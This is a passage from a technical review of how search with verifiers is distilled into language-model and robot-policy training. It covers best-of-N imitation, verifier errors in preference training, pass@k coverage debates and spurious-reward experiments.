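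The judging-only models solved about as many problems on average as the others and wrote much shorter answers. Scores differed more on some individual tests. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the one trained to judge scored 3.8 points higher on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, but 6.4 points lower on the 2025 AIME, a harder competition.

Training to judge solutions improved solving more than training to solve improved judging. Training the smallest model to solve problems raised its accuracy in judging another model's solutions only from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training it to judge raised this to 62.3%. The judging training also made the model's verdicts useful at test time. On MATH500, adding them to a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% after training to judge, but lowered it from 54.2% to 53.0% after training to solve.

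Chen and colleagues think the judging-only models learned to notice mistakes while solving a problem. To test this, they used GPT-4.1 to insert errors into partial solutions and asked the models to continue them. The model trained to judge recovered from the errors more often than both the original model and the one trained to solve. Another possible explanation is that judging a solution often involves solving the problem again, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards correct solving. In either case, the generator improved without training on selected solutions, although a checker's marks were the only reward.

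V-STaR had the opposite result. As Hosseini and colleagues trained their verifier, it became much better at choosing among the generator's solutions, but its own ability to write correct solutions soon declined. Their verifier learned to assign probabilities to finished solutions, while the Qwen models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This difference may explain the opposite results, though neither paper tests it directly. The V-STaR result shows that a model with good judgment can't necessarily use it to write answers.

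### Training a generator for use with a verifier

A developer who plans to keep the verifier at test time may want a different generator from one who plans to remove it. With an exact checker, one good answer among 32 is enough, so there is little value in making an already likely answer more likely. Chow and colleagues built this into their training. One version of their method trains only on correct answers and gives each of them the weight:

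N × p^(N−1) × (1 − p) / (1 − p^N)

Here p is the generator's chance of failing the problem in one attempt. With N = 32, the weight is 0.85 for a problem the generator solves 1% of the time and 0.006 for one it solves 20% of the time. Nearly all the training effort therefore goes to problems the generator might still fail to solve in 32 attempts. A generator with only one attempt would usually gain more from practice on problems it solves 20% of the time.

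This kind of training raised Gemma 2B's pass@32 on competition mathematics from 60.0% to 67.0%, and it raised pass@16 on code from 61.6% to 67.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered both.

Different generators worked best with an exact checker and with a learned verifier. When a learned verifier chose among 32 answers, a model trained for best-of-32 with that same verifier scored 30.8%, 4 points above the base model. Models trained with exact rewards improved by much less. The model trained for the learned verifier showed no significant improvement in pass@32, because it had learned to write answers that this verifier could judge well rather than to find correct answers to more problems.

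Training for best-of-32 with the learned verifier also raised single-attempt accuracy, so the two aims don't always conflict. But a developer who compares training methods only by single-attempt accuracy, or only by accuracy with a verifier, could reject the method that works best in the other setting.

### The measurements side by side

The table lists the experiments with enough figures to calculate a retained share or a residual gain. As before, A and B are the starting generator without and with the verifier, and C and D are the trained generator without and with it.

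| Experiment | A | B | C | D | Retained share | Residual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, GSM8K, trained on tree search results | 41.4% | 51.9% | 47.9% | 54.1% | 62% | 6.2 |
| Same, trained on 100 samples per problem | 41.4% | 51.9% | 47.5% | – | 58% | – |
| Chow and colleagues, competition mathematics, best-of-32 | 22% | 26.8% | 26% | 30.8% | 83% | 4.8 |
| Wu and Raghunathan, hard mathematics, own feedback | 23.7% | 30.4% | 29.8% | 39.4% | 91% | 9.6 |
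| Same, trained verifier | 23.7% | – | 31.2% | 43.3% | – | 12.1 |
| Hosseini and colleagues, MBPP, best-of-64 | – | – | 46.3% | 53.2% | – | 6.9 |

The retained shares are imprecise because small errors in the gains change them a lot. An error of two points in Feng and colleagues' amortized gain would change their retained share by 19 percentage points, and an error of one point in Chow and colleagues' would change theirs by 21. The starting models also differ, since Wu and Raghunathan's generator had already been trained with reinforcement learning. A higher share in one row is therefore weak evidence that its training method transfers more of the search gain.

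The residual gains are more informative. In all three experiments with figures for B and D, putting the verifier back after training raised accuracy above B, the level that search had already reached. The increase over B was 2.2 points for Feng and colleagues, 4.0 for Chow and colleagues, and 9.0 for Wu and Raghunathan's model with its own feedback. If training had only moved the verifier's contribution into the generator, accuracy would have risen only to B. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiment, the generator is also the verifier, so part of the increase may come from better judging.

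The formula for best-of-N suggests an explanation for the other two experiments. Training raises the generator's chance of solving problems that it had solved only occasionally, so a verifier choosing among several attempts has more correct answers to find.

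## Learned verifiers in dialogue, vision and robot control

Mathematics problems can have an answer key during training, but no answer key can show whether a reply is helpful or a summary is good. A learned verifier therefore has to choose the training examples as well as the answers at test time, and the generator can learn the verifier's mistakes. Robot control is an intermediate case, because a simulator can confirm that a robot has stacked two blocks, but no exact checker can determine which movement the robot should make next.

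### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Best-of-N gives training a definite target, so a developer can measure how closely a trained model matches it with a single sample. Gui and colleagues compared three ways of training a model to match best-of-N. They used Pythia-2.8b, a small language model already fine-tuned on responses that people preferred, to reply to users and summarize online posts. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model (a learned verifier) ranked them.

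The simplest method is to fine-tune on the winning responses. With unlimited data, this would reproduce best-of-8 exactly, but in practice it barely improved on the starting model. Gui and colleagues attribute this to inefficient use of data. A likely reason is that most of the words in a winning response have little to do with why it won, and the training data doesn't show which ones do.

The second method also uses the losers. Selection makes the best of N responses more likely relative to the worst, and the average increase is known in advance. If no two responses tie, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by:

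(N − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1))

For N = 2, the log-odds of winners over losers rise by 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For N = 8, they rise by 18.15, which multiplies the odds by about 76 million. The factor is this large because best-of-8 almost never returns a response that ranks near the bottom. The second method trains the model until the odds have risen by this amount. N determines the target, so the developer doesn't have to choose it.

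This method controls only the odds between the two responses, so the model can make both less likely as long as the loser's probability falls further. The lost probability shifts to other responses, which Gui and colleagues found tended to be very long. Their third method, BoNBoN, prevents this by adding the first method's training objective to the second's, so the winners must also stay likely.

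A model trained with BoNBoN at N = 8 beat the starting model in about 85% of comparisons. In theory, using best-of-8 search at test time wins 8/9 of the time, or 89%. A model has a 50% win rate against itself, so search gains 39 points and training gains about 35, or about 90% of the gain from search.

The same reward model chose the training responses and judged these comparisons, so the 90% measures how well the trained model learned the reward model's preferences, not how good the responses were. It also shows that those preferences follow a pattern, because a model trained on random scores could not have learned anything that applied to new prompts.

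The win rate also doesn't measure side effects. Gui and colleagues trained other models with two standard preference-learning methods, including direct preference optimization. Some of these models matched BoNBoN's win rate, but their responses were nearly twice as long on average as the starting model's, whereas real best-of-8 hardly changes the length. Two models can therefore keep the same share of the gain from search but differ in how closely they imitate the search.

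### Matching the distribution in repeated rounds

Sessa and colleagues developed BOND, which measures the divergence between the model and best-of-N in both directions. The first divergence is large when the model fails to write responses that best-of-N would return, and reducing it amounts to fine-tuning on the responses best-of-N selects. The second is large when the model writes responses that best-of-N would rarely return.

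Reducing the second divergence is a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the logarithm of a response's rank, the fraction of the base model's responses that score no higher. The reward is −0.69 at a rank of 50%, −0.11 at 90% and −4.6 at 1%, so training, like best-of-N itself, mainly makes bad responses less likely. Sessa and colleagues estimated a response's rank by drawing 16 responses from the base model and counting how many scored no higher.

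In a test on summarizing articles with N = 8, giving the two divergences equal weight brought the model closer to best-of-8 in both directions. Fine-tuning on winners alone produced lower-ranking summaries, consistent with Gui and colleagues' weak result for the same method. Sessa and colleagues measured divergences and ranks instead of win rates, so their results include no retained share to compare with BoNBoN's 90%.

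Training this way with a large N takes a lot of compute and magnifies errors in the estimated ranks. BOND can instead work in rounds with a small N. The developer keeps a copy of the generator, called the anchor, and trains the generator towards the anchor's best-of-2 or best-of-4. The developer then makes the trained generator the new anchor and repeats the process. Models trained towards a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 stopped improving, with the smallest N stopping first, while models trained in rounds kept improving.

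The practical version, J-BOND, needs three responses per prompt, two from the anchor and one from the generator. It fine-tunes the generator on the better anchor response. The generator's response gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and zero otherwise. A response of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is (−log 16)/4, or about −0.69, which matches the rank formula. Google used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models.

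As with AlphaGo Zero, repeated rounds can take the model past the search it first learned from. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that if every round imitates best-of-N perfectly, the generator approaches one that no other generator can beat more than half the time, by the verifier's scores. Such a generator writes only the responses that the verifier scores highest.

That is a good outcome if the responses the verifier scores highest are in fact good, but if it scores some of them too high, repeated training can concentrate on those. Sessa and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger when N is too large. Yang and colleagues analyze a version that mixes some of the base model back in after each round, which keeps the final generator closer to the base model.

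### VERITAS: steering a robot, then training it

Zhang and Shah's *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) presents VERITAS, a system that uses a verifier both to steer a robot policy and to collect training data for it. The policy is a version of π0, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

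Before each run, a general vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the relevant objects and draw a path of five to ten points for the robot's gripper. During the run, the policy repeatedly proposes several short sequences of movements. The system calculates where each sequence would take the gripper in the image, and the robot carries out the one that stays closest to the path. On the real robots, Zhang and Shah used five candidates. Scoring them took less than a millisecond because the vision-language model draws the path only once.

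This verifier is fairly crude. It checks whether the gripper is near a line, not whether it is holding anything, and the path stays the same if an object moves. The verifier also depends on the policy to propose movements that work. In the real-robot tests, Zhang and Shah also tried PIVOT, an earlier method that has no trained policy and uses a vision-language model to choose among simple preset movements. PIVOT never completed a task.

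They then fine-tuned the simulation policy on 656 successful steered runs and tested it without the verifier. They report these gains as percentages, but the block-stacking figures show that the unit is percentage points.

| Test | Verifier in use | Gain over the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Four simulated tasks, steered | Yes | 12.6 points |
| Four simulated tasks, fine-tuned | No | 9.7 points |
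| Simulated block stacking, fine-tuned | No | 27.9 points (31.3% to 59.2%) |
| Four real-robot tasks, steered | Yes | 35 points |

The first two rows are the closest match because they cover the same base policy and tasks, and together they give a retained share of 77%. The comparison would be uneven if the 12.6 points were an average over the several verifiers Zhang and Shah tried in simulation, since the training runs came from the best one. But the episode counts suggest that the 12.6 points come from a single verifier. Of the 1,160 steered episodes they report, 200 were on real robots. The other 960 match the number used to test the fine-tuned policy, which is how many one verifier would need under the same test procedure.

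The 35 points were measured with other policies on other tasks, so comparing them with the 9.7 would make training look far less effective than it was. The block-stacking result is also unrepresentative, since it accounts for 72% of the total gain from fine-tuning and the other three tasks improved by only 3.6 points on average. The success rates are consistent with 240 episodes per task, which would give a difference a standard error of up to 4.6 points. The improvement in block stacking is clear, but the evidence for the other tasks is weak.

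The retained share is also hard to interpret because two verifiers selected the training data. The path verifier chose the movements in each run, and then Zhang and Shah discarded every run in which the robot failed the task, leaving 656 successful runs. The steered policy had no such success check at test time, so the fine-tuned policy learned from runs with a higher success rate than steering alone could produce.

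Zhang and Shah didn't run a control that fine-tuned the policy on successful runs it completed without steering, so some or even most of the 9.7-point gain could come from the success check rather than the steering. Such runs would have been easy to collect, because the base policy already stacked the blocks in 31.3% of attempts. They also didn't test the fine-tuned policy with the path verifier switched back on, so it is unknown how much the verifier would still add after fine-tuning.

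On real robots, they compared training on steered runs with training on human demonstrations, using 50 examples of each. The policy trained on steered runs put a carrot on a plate in 70% of trials and picked up a computer mouse in 65%. The policy trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 65% and 60% of trials, respectively. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so each 5-point difference is a single trial. The results suggest that the two kinds of data are about equally useful, but are too imprecise to show that either is better.

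Zhang and Shah found that steering helped most on tasks that were hard for the policy, and suggest that the policy's proposals vary more on those tasks. In another test, they made candidates by adding small random changes to a single movement instead of sampling whole sequences. The path verifier then improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others, while RoboMonkey, a verifier designed for small corrections, improved it on all four.

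### Putting search into the evaluator

VERITAS moves some of the benefit of search into the policy. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead leave the policy unchanged and train an evaluator on the results of search, because they were concerned that fine-tuning a general robot policy on particular tasks would narrow what it can do.

They first measured how often robot policies succeed in simulation when given several attempts. The average success rate rose from 33% with one attempt to 92% with 32 attempts. On the hardest task, stacking cubes, it rose from 2% to 50%. By the looser definition of knowledge, the policies already knew how to do most of the tasks. But this measurement counts a task as solved if any complete attempt succeeds, whereas a working robot has to choose its next movement before it sees the outcome.

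The SVA system learns to make that choice from tree search in a simulator. The search tries actions that the policy proposes, lets the policy finish the run from there, and records the reward. A small model with 0.8 billion parameters then learns to predict that reward from the observation, the instruction and the proposed action. It makes five predictions for each action. At test time, the system no longer needs the simulator. It scores each action by averaging the five predictions and subtracting a penalty if they disagree, and it can add a bonus if the policy proposes the action often.

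SVA runs tree search only during training and uses it to improve the verifier, leaving the policy unchanged. Without the verifier, the policy performs exactly as it did at the start, so the retained share is zero by design. This result doesn't show whether the policy could have learned from the same search results, because it was not trained on them.

On a two-armed robot, SVA raised the success rate over five tasks from 42.8% to 55.6%, with 250 trials per method. The gain was 10.4 points in tidy scenes and 15.2 points in scenes with irrelevant objects. The policy had already been fine-tuned on 500 demonstrations from the robot, and the evaluator had been adapted to the same data, so "frozen" means only that neither changed during the test.

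An experiment on simulated navigation shows what each part contributed. The policy was Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that plans a robot's actions.

| How the system chose a plan | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 39.2% |
| Majority vote over several plans | 43.3% |
| Evaluator trained on the policy's ordinary runs | 50.8% |
| Evaluator trained on tree search | 56.1% |

Tree search accounted for about 5 of the 17 points. Most of the rest could come from an evaluator trained on ordinary runs, which also show which actions tend to lead to success.

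One of the paper's examples shows why voting fell short. The instruction mentions an apple on a sofa but asks the robot to find a plate and move it to a brown table. Of the model's sampled plans, 44% sent the robot to the sofa first and only 6% sent it for the plate. The evaluator scored the rarer plan higher, and the robot reached the table in four steps.

An evaluator kept separate from the policy can also be reused with other policies. Xie and colleagues trained one evaluator for each of two simulated benchmarks, using searches with a Qwen3.5 model, and then used each evaluator unchanged with five language models, including GPT-4o and a Gemma model. Average success rose by 15.4 points on one benchmark and 13.2 on the other. If they had instead trained a single policy on the search results, the other four models would not have benefited.

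SVA's gains don't show that it is better to train an evaluator on the results of search than to train the policy on them. The main experiments compare ways of choosing among a policy's actions, but don't include a policy fine-tuned on the same tree-search data. On SimplerEnv, the simulated benchmark that Zhang and Shah also used, SVA raised the success rate of a π0 policy by 12.2 points, close to the 12.6 points that VERITAS gained with steering. More than half of SVA's gain again came from stacking.

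### Errors that training can preserve

A verifier's mistake at test time spoils one answer, but in training it changes the generator's weights and can affect answers to other questions. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) studied this with three Qwen models that answer questions about images. Each model wrote four answers to every training question, and one of two Gemini models scored them without seeing the correct answer. Lin then used direct preference optimization to train each model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

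The table shows the change in accuracy without the verifier, on the questions used to create the training data and on held-out questions. MathVista tests mathematics with images, and MMMU covers 30 academic subjects. The MMMU figures are averages over all six pairings of model and verifier, while the MathVista figures come from one pairing.

| Benchmark | Training questions | Held-out questions |
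|---|---|---|
| MathVista | +9.6 points | +8.0 points |
| MMMU | +3.5 points | −1.4 points |
| ScienceQA (image questions) | +5.1 points | −1.2 points |

On MathVista, nearly all of the improvement carried over to new questions. On the other two benchmarks, the generator improved on the training questions but got slightly worse on new ones, so a developer who tested only on the training questions would wrongly conclude that it had retained the verifier's benefit. If search with the verifier improved accuracy on those two benchmarks, the retained share would be positive on the training questions and negative on the new ones.

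The training data contained no correct answers, so the models weren't just memorizing them. But the verifier's choices carried some information about each question that may not help on the next one, as in the guessing game with fresh random codes.

The MMMU result is partly uncertain because all six pairings share a held-out set of only 200 questions, so a fall of 1.4 points could be chance. There is better evidence that the gain on the training questions did not carry over, since accuracy rose on the training questions in five of the six pairings but on the held-out questions in only two.

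Verifier errors explain only part of the problem. Lin repeated the MMMU training using the correct answers to decide which response to prefer. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points on the training questions but by only 0.8 on the held-out ones. When the verifier chose the preferred responses instead, its errors turned that held-out gain into a slight loss.

Lin separates these two effects by comparing the directions in which training pushes the model's weights. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they conflict. Fidelity, F, compares the verifier's push with the push from correct judgments on the same questions. Transferability, T, compares the correct push on the training questions with the correct push on held-out ones. The verifier's push is certain to help on held-out questions, at least for a very small training step, if:

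arccos F + arccos T < 90°

For MathVista, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78, which gives angles of about 40° and 39°, so the condition holds. For one MMMU pairing, F was 0.38 and T was 0.31, which gives 68° and 72°. The condition fails, but that alone doesn't prove that training will do harm. Lin therefore measured the cosine between the verifier's push and the correct held-out push directly. It was −0.13 at the start of training and −0.22 by the end, so the verifier was pushing the model slightly the wrong way throughout.

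The verifier's most damaging error is to rank a wrong answer above a right one. At the start of training, a reversed pair like this pushes the weights in exactly the opposite direction to the correct pair. The push can become stronger as the model improves. With Lin's settings, a reversed pair pushes 2.7 times as hard as a correct one once training has raised the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 10.

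In one pairing, 12% of the 230 training pairs were reversals, in which a wrong answer was preferred to a right one. The preferred answer was right in only 41% of pairs. In the remaining 47%, both answers were wrong, and training still made one of them more likely.

Lin reduced the damage by keeping only pairs in which the verifier was at least 90% confident in the preferred answer. In the same pairing, this left 121 pairs, raised the share with a correct preferred answer to 64%, and cut reversals to about 5%. Selecting pairs by the difference between the two scores didn't work, because a large difference can simply mean that the other answer is terrible.

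Across the six MMMU pairings, held-out accuracy rose by an average of 1.0 points with the confidence filter and fell by 1.4 points without it. Filtered training did better in every pairing. For the pairing with 230 pairs, held-out accuracy averaged 54.0% over three training runs, compared with 51.4% before training and 50.5% with unfiltered training. Using the correct answers instead of the verifier to order the responses to the same selected questions raised accuracy only to 54.8%, so the verifier's remaining errors after filtering lowered accuracy by less than a point.

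## Whether the trained model's abilities were already in the base model

When a generator scores higher without the verifier after training, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may more reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers try to tell which by sampling the base and trained models many times on the same problems and comparing their pass@k as k grows. If the base model catches up or overtakes, training mainly made an existing ability more reliable, but if the trained model stays ahead at large k, training may have added a new one.

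Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning against an exact checker rather than fine-tuning on selected answers. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each training problem and gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. To get each answer's weight, it subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, then repeats the process with new samples.

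Verifier-selected fine-tuning trains a generator only on its correct answers, so it may narrow the generator's outputs to a different degree than the other method. But both methods use only the generator's own attempts, so results about which problems training can teach a generator to solve probably apply to both.

### Why the curves can cross

Suppose a base model can solve 90% of Countdown puzzles, with a 10% chance per attempt on each. After training, it can solve only 60% of the puzzles, but with a 50% chance per attempt on each.

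| Samples per puzzle | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 30% |
| 4 | 31% | 56% |
| 16 | 73% | 60% |
| 64 | 90% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 11 samples. With an exact checker, best-of-k then works worse with the trained model (condition D) than with the base model (condition B). D scored higher than B in the three earlier language-model experiments, but those used learned verifiers or self-checking, and their searches were fairly small.

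Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether base models overtake their trained versions when both get more attempts at problems in mathematics, code and images. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and LLaMA base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

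They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves and tested it on 821 held-out competition problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Using an exact checker to pick the best of 256 samples raised the base model's score by 58.9 points. Training on the checker's choices raised the score without the checker by 18.1 points, or 31% of that gain. Adding the checker back raised the trained model's score by another 35.6 points, but this was still 5.2 points below the base model with the checker. Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%, while pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5%.

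The narrowing was slight at first. After 150 steps, three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried had a pass@256 on the held-out problems equal to the base model's or a fraction of a point higher. Most of the drop in pass@256 came later, when pass@1 was barely rising. A developer who stopped at 150 steps would have gotten most of the improvement in pass@1 while losing little coverage.

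The trained model's less varied output explains part of its loss in pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the base model had missed. They conclude that the base model's ability bounds the trained model's. That is nearly true for these models and sampling budgets, with the one coding problem as an exception.

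Their other evidence is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over the text's tokens. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical solutions. This suggests that training hadn't introduced an unfamiliar way of reasoning, but the test covered only two problems.

### Problems gained and problems lost

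*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) disputed the idea of a fixed boundary. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), *ProRL* reported new reasoning patterns after training but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. It suggested that earlier experiments had trained on a single subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could explore properly. The *ProRL* training ran much longer and used several measures to keep the model's outputs varied.

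Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, ran a larger test of the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash*. They sorted questions by whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither produced at least one correct answer. Each model got up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics, up to 16,384 on the Reasoning Gym puzzle collection, and 1,024 or 2,048 on most other tasks.

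| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses exceeded gains for all eight trained models in the comparison, though only narrowly for some. The larger models had little room to gain because their starting models already solved most of the questions.

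Results on individual tasks varied much more. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL solved 96% of the questions with one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, including coloring graphs with 20 vertices, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. These three tasks support the claim that long training can reach solutions that the starting model practically never writes, but they are a small part of the total.

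The counts depend on the number of attempts, because a question counts as unsolved when no attempt produces a correct answer. If 8,192 attempts all fail, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.04%, but it could still be 0.01%. Training that raised it from 0.01% to 5% would count as a gain in this test, even though the starting model might also have solved the question with more attempts. Whether that is a new ability depends on how many attempts are realistic.

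Chance also moves questions between the columns. A model with a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving a question on each attempt will succeed within 1,024 attempts only 63% of the time, so if the same model were run twice, exactly one run would solve the question 47% of the time. This random variation should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain 23 losses against 16 gains, but it can't easily explain 175 against 48.

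Wu, Xuan and colleagues also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of reinforcement learning. On one set of olympiad problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On two harder sets, coverage rose above its starting level at some intermediate checkpoints but was below it by the end. Testing only the finished model would not have shown those gains.

Training doesn't have to reduce coverage. With the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and dataset, supervised fine-tuning kept or raised pass@256 on all six mathematics benchmarks, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. On Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 41% with one attempt and 55% with 256, compared with 36% and 67% for the fine-tuned model. These results don't show how fine-tuning on the model's own verifier-selected solutions would do, because the solutions in the dataset came from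 outside the model.

### Lucky guesses and sound reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the chance of this happening at least once rises with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the answer to a given problem within 1,024 guesses. Some of the base models' success at large k could therefore come from guessing.

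To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read solutions to problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that looked easy to guess, at least one of its solutions was sound for five of the six problems they could judge. The trained model's figures were similar, at 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. The base model also overtook the trained model in code when both were given enough attempts, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by luck.

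Wen and colleagues instead used their own measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, on five mathematics benchmarks with up to 1,024 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged each solution several times.

With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with or overtook the trained model, as in the earlier study. With CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks, the base model already reasoned correctly within a few attempts, so there was little room for improvement. Training did not improve results on Minerva, perhaps because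 it used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

They also prove that rewarding correct answers tends to reinforce correct reasoning, even though the checker doesn't evaluate the reasoning. The proof assumes that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. Suppose correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, incorrect reasoning does so 10% of the time, and the model reasons correctly 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26, and GRPO's average weight is +1.46 for solutions with correct reasoning and −0.36 for the others.

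This theorem describes how correct reasoning becomes more frequent in a model that already reasons correctly some of the time, and it covers only the training problems. It therefore doesn't settle where the reasoning came from. The CoT-pass@k curves are better evidence, but each AIME has only 30 problems, and a lead at 1,024 attempts could disappear at 100,000.

The judge could also have affected the comparison. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips steps would score badly even if it had found the right method. A lenient judge would help the base model, because over many attempts the judge would eventually accept a flawed solution. To reduce both risks, Wen and colleagues read some of the hardest cases themselves and applied three standards, ranging from accepting a solution if any one judgment was favorable to accepting it only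 if all of them were.

The two groups' results don't directly contradict each other. Yue and colleagues checked a few hard problems that a base model had solved, and for most of them found at least one solution with sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that a larger base model solved fewer AIME problems with sound reasoning than its trained version did in the same number of attempts.

Arithmetic with long decimal answers avoids the problem of guessing. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated expressions with answers like 8586.00036544592. With correct rewards, the model surpassed what they treat as the base model's performance ceiling. For MATH-500, they had used the base model's pass@16 as this ceiling, but many of the other curves crossed only after hundreds of attempts.

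Work from 2026 has continued the dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems, called a curriculum, can give a model abilities that its base model lacked. Wu and Raghunathan's feedback training also suggests this, because it raised first-attempt accuracy on problems that the original model had failed 32 times in a row. But a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem would fail that often about a fifth of the time, so the original model may already have had a modest ability to solve these problems.

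Sampling many answers also helps to separate weak reasoning from bad formatting. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses pass@k with many attempts to evaluate base models on hard problems, partly because these models often make formatting errors. When training corrects these errors, pass@1 rises even if the model's reasoning stays the same.

### Random and wrong rewards

The pass@k test compares what two models can do, but doesn't show what the verifier contributed to the difference. A more direct control keeps the training procedure but replaces the verifier's verdicts with useless ones. Shao, Li and colleagues did this with several model families in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

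| Answers rewarded in training | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| The most common answer, only on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 points |
| Answers chosen at random, with a 50% chance each | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, but they produced 74% of the gain from correct ones. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved with most of these rewards. In other model families, correct rewards raised OLMo2-7B's score by 15.5 points and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by about 7, but random and wrong rewards left both scores about the same or lowered them.

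The difference seems to come from what the models learned before this training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. During training with random rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to over 95%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

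Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code. Making it begin each solution with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, while the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. When solutions with Python received no reward, rewarding correct formatting no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers still did, so code can't be the whole explanation.

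Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, which stops an update from changing a token's probability too far from its value when the answers were sampled. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out, because GRPO's weights average zero when rewards are random. Suppose the limit is 20% of the original probability in either direction. A token at 90% would reach its upper limit only at 108%, and probabilities can't exceed 100%, so clipping limits only its decreases. A token at 10% can rise only to 12% before the updates stop. Over many random updates, this favors whatever the model already tends to do.

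Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains; scores rose in some runs and fell in others. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's outputs are. Ordinary verifier-selected fine-tuning has no such clipping, and training a model on a random selection of its own answers should, on average, leave it roughly unchanged. The 21.4-point gain therefore may not apply to verifier-selected fine-tuning, although any method that makes a model's usual habits more frequent could produce similar gains.

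### Test problems the model had already seen

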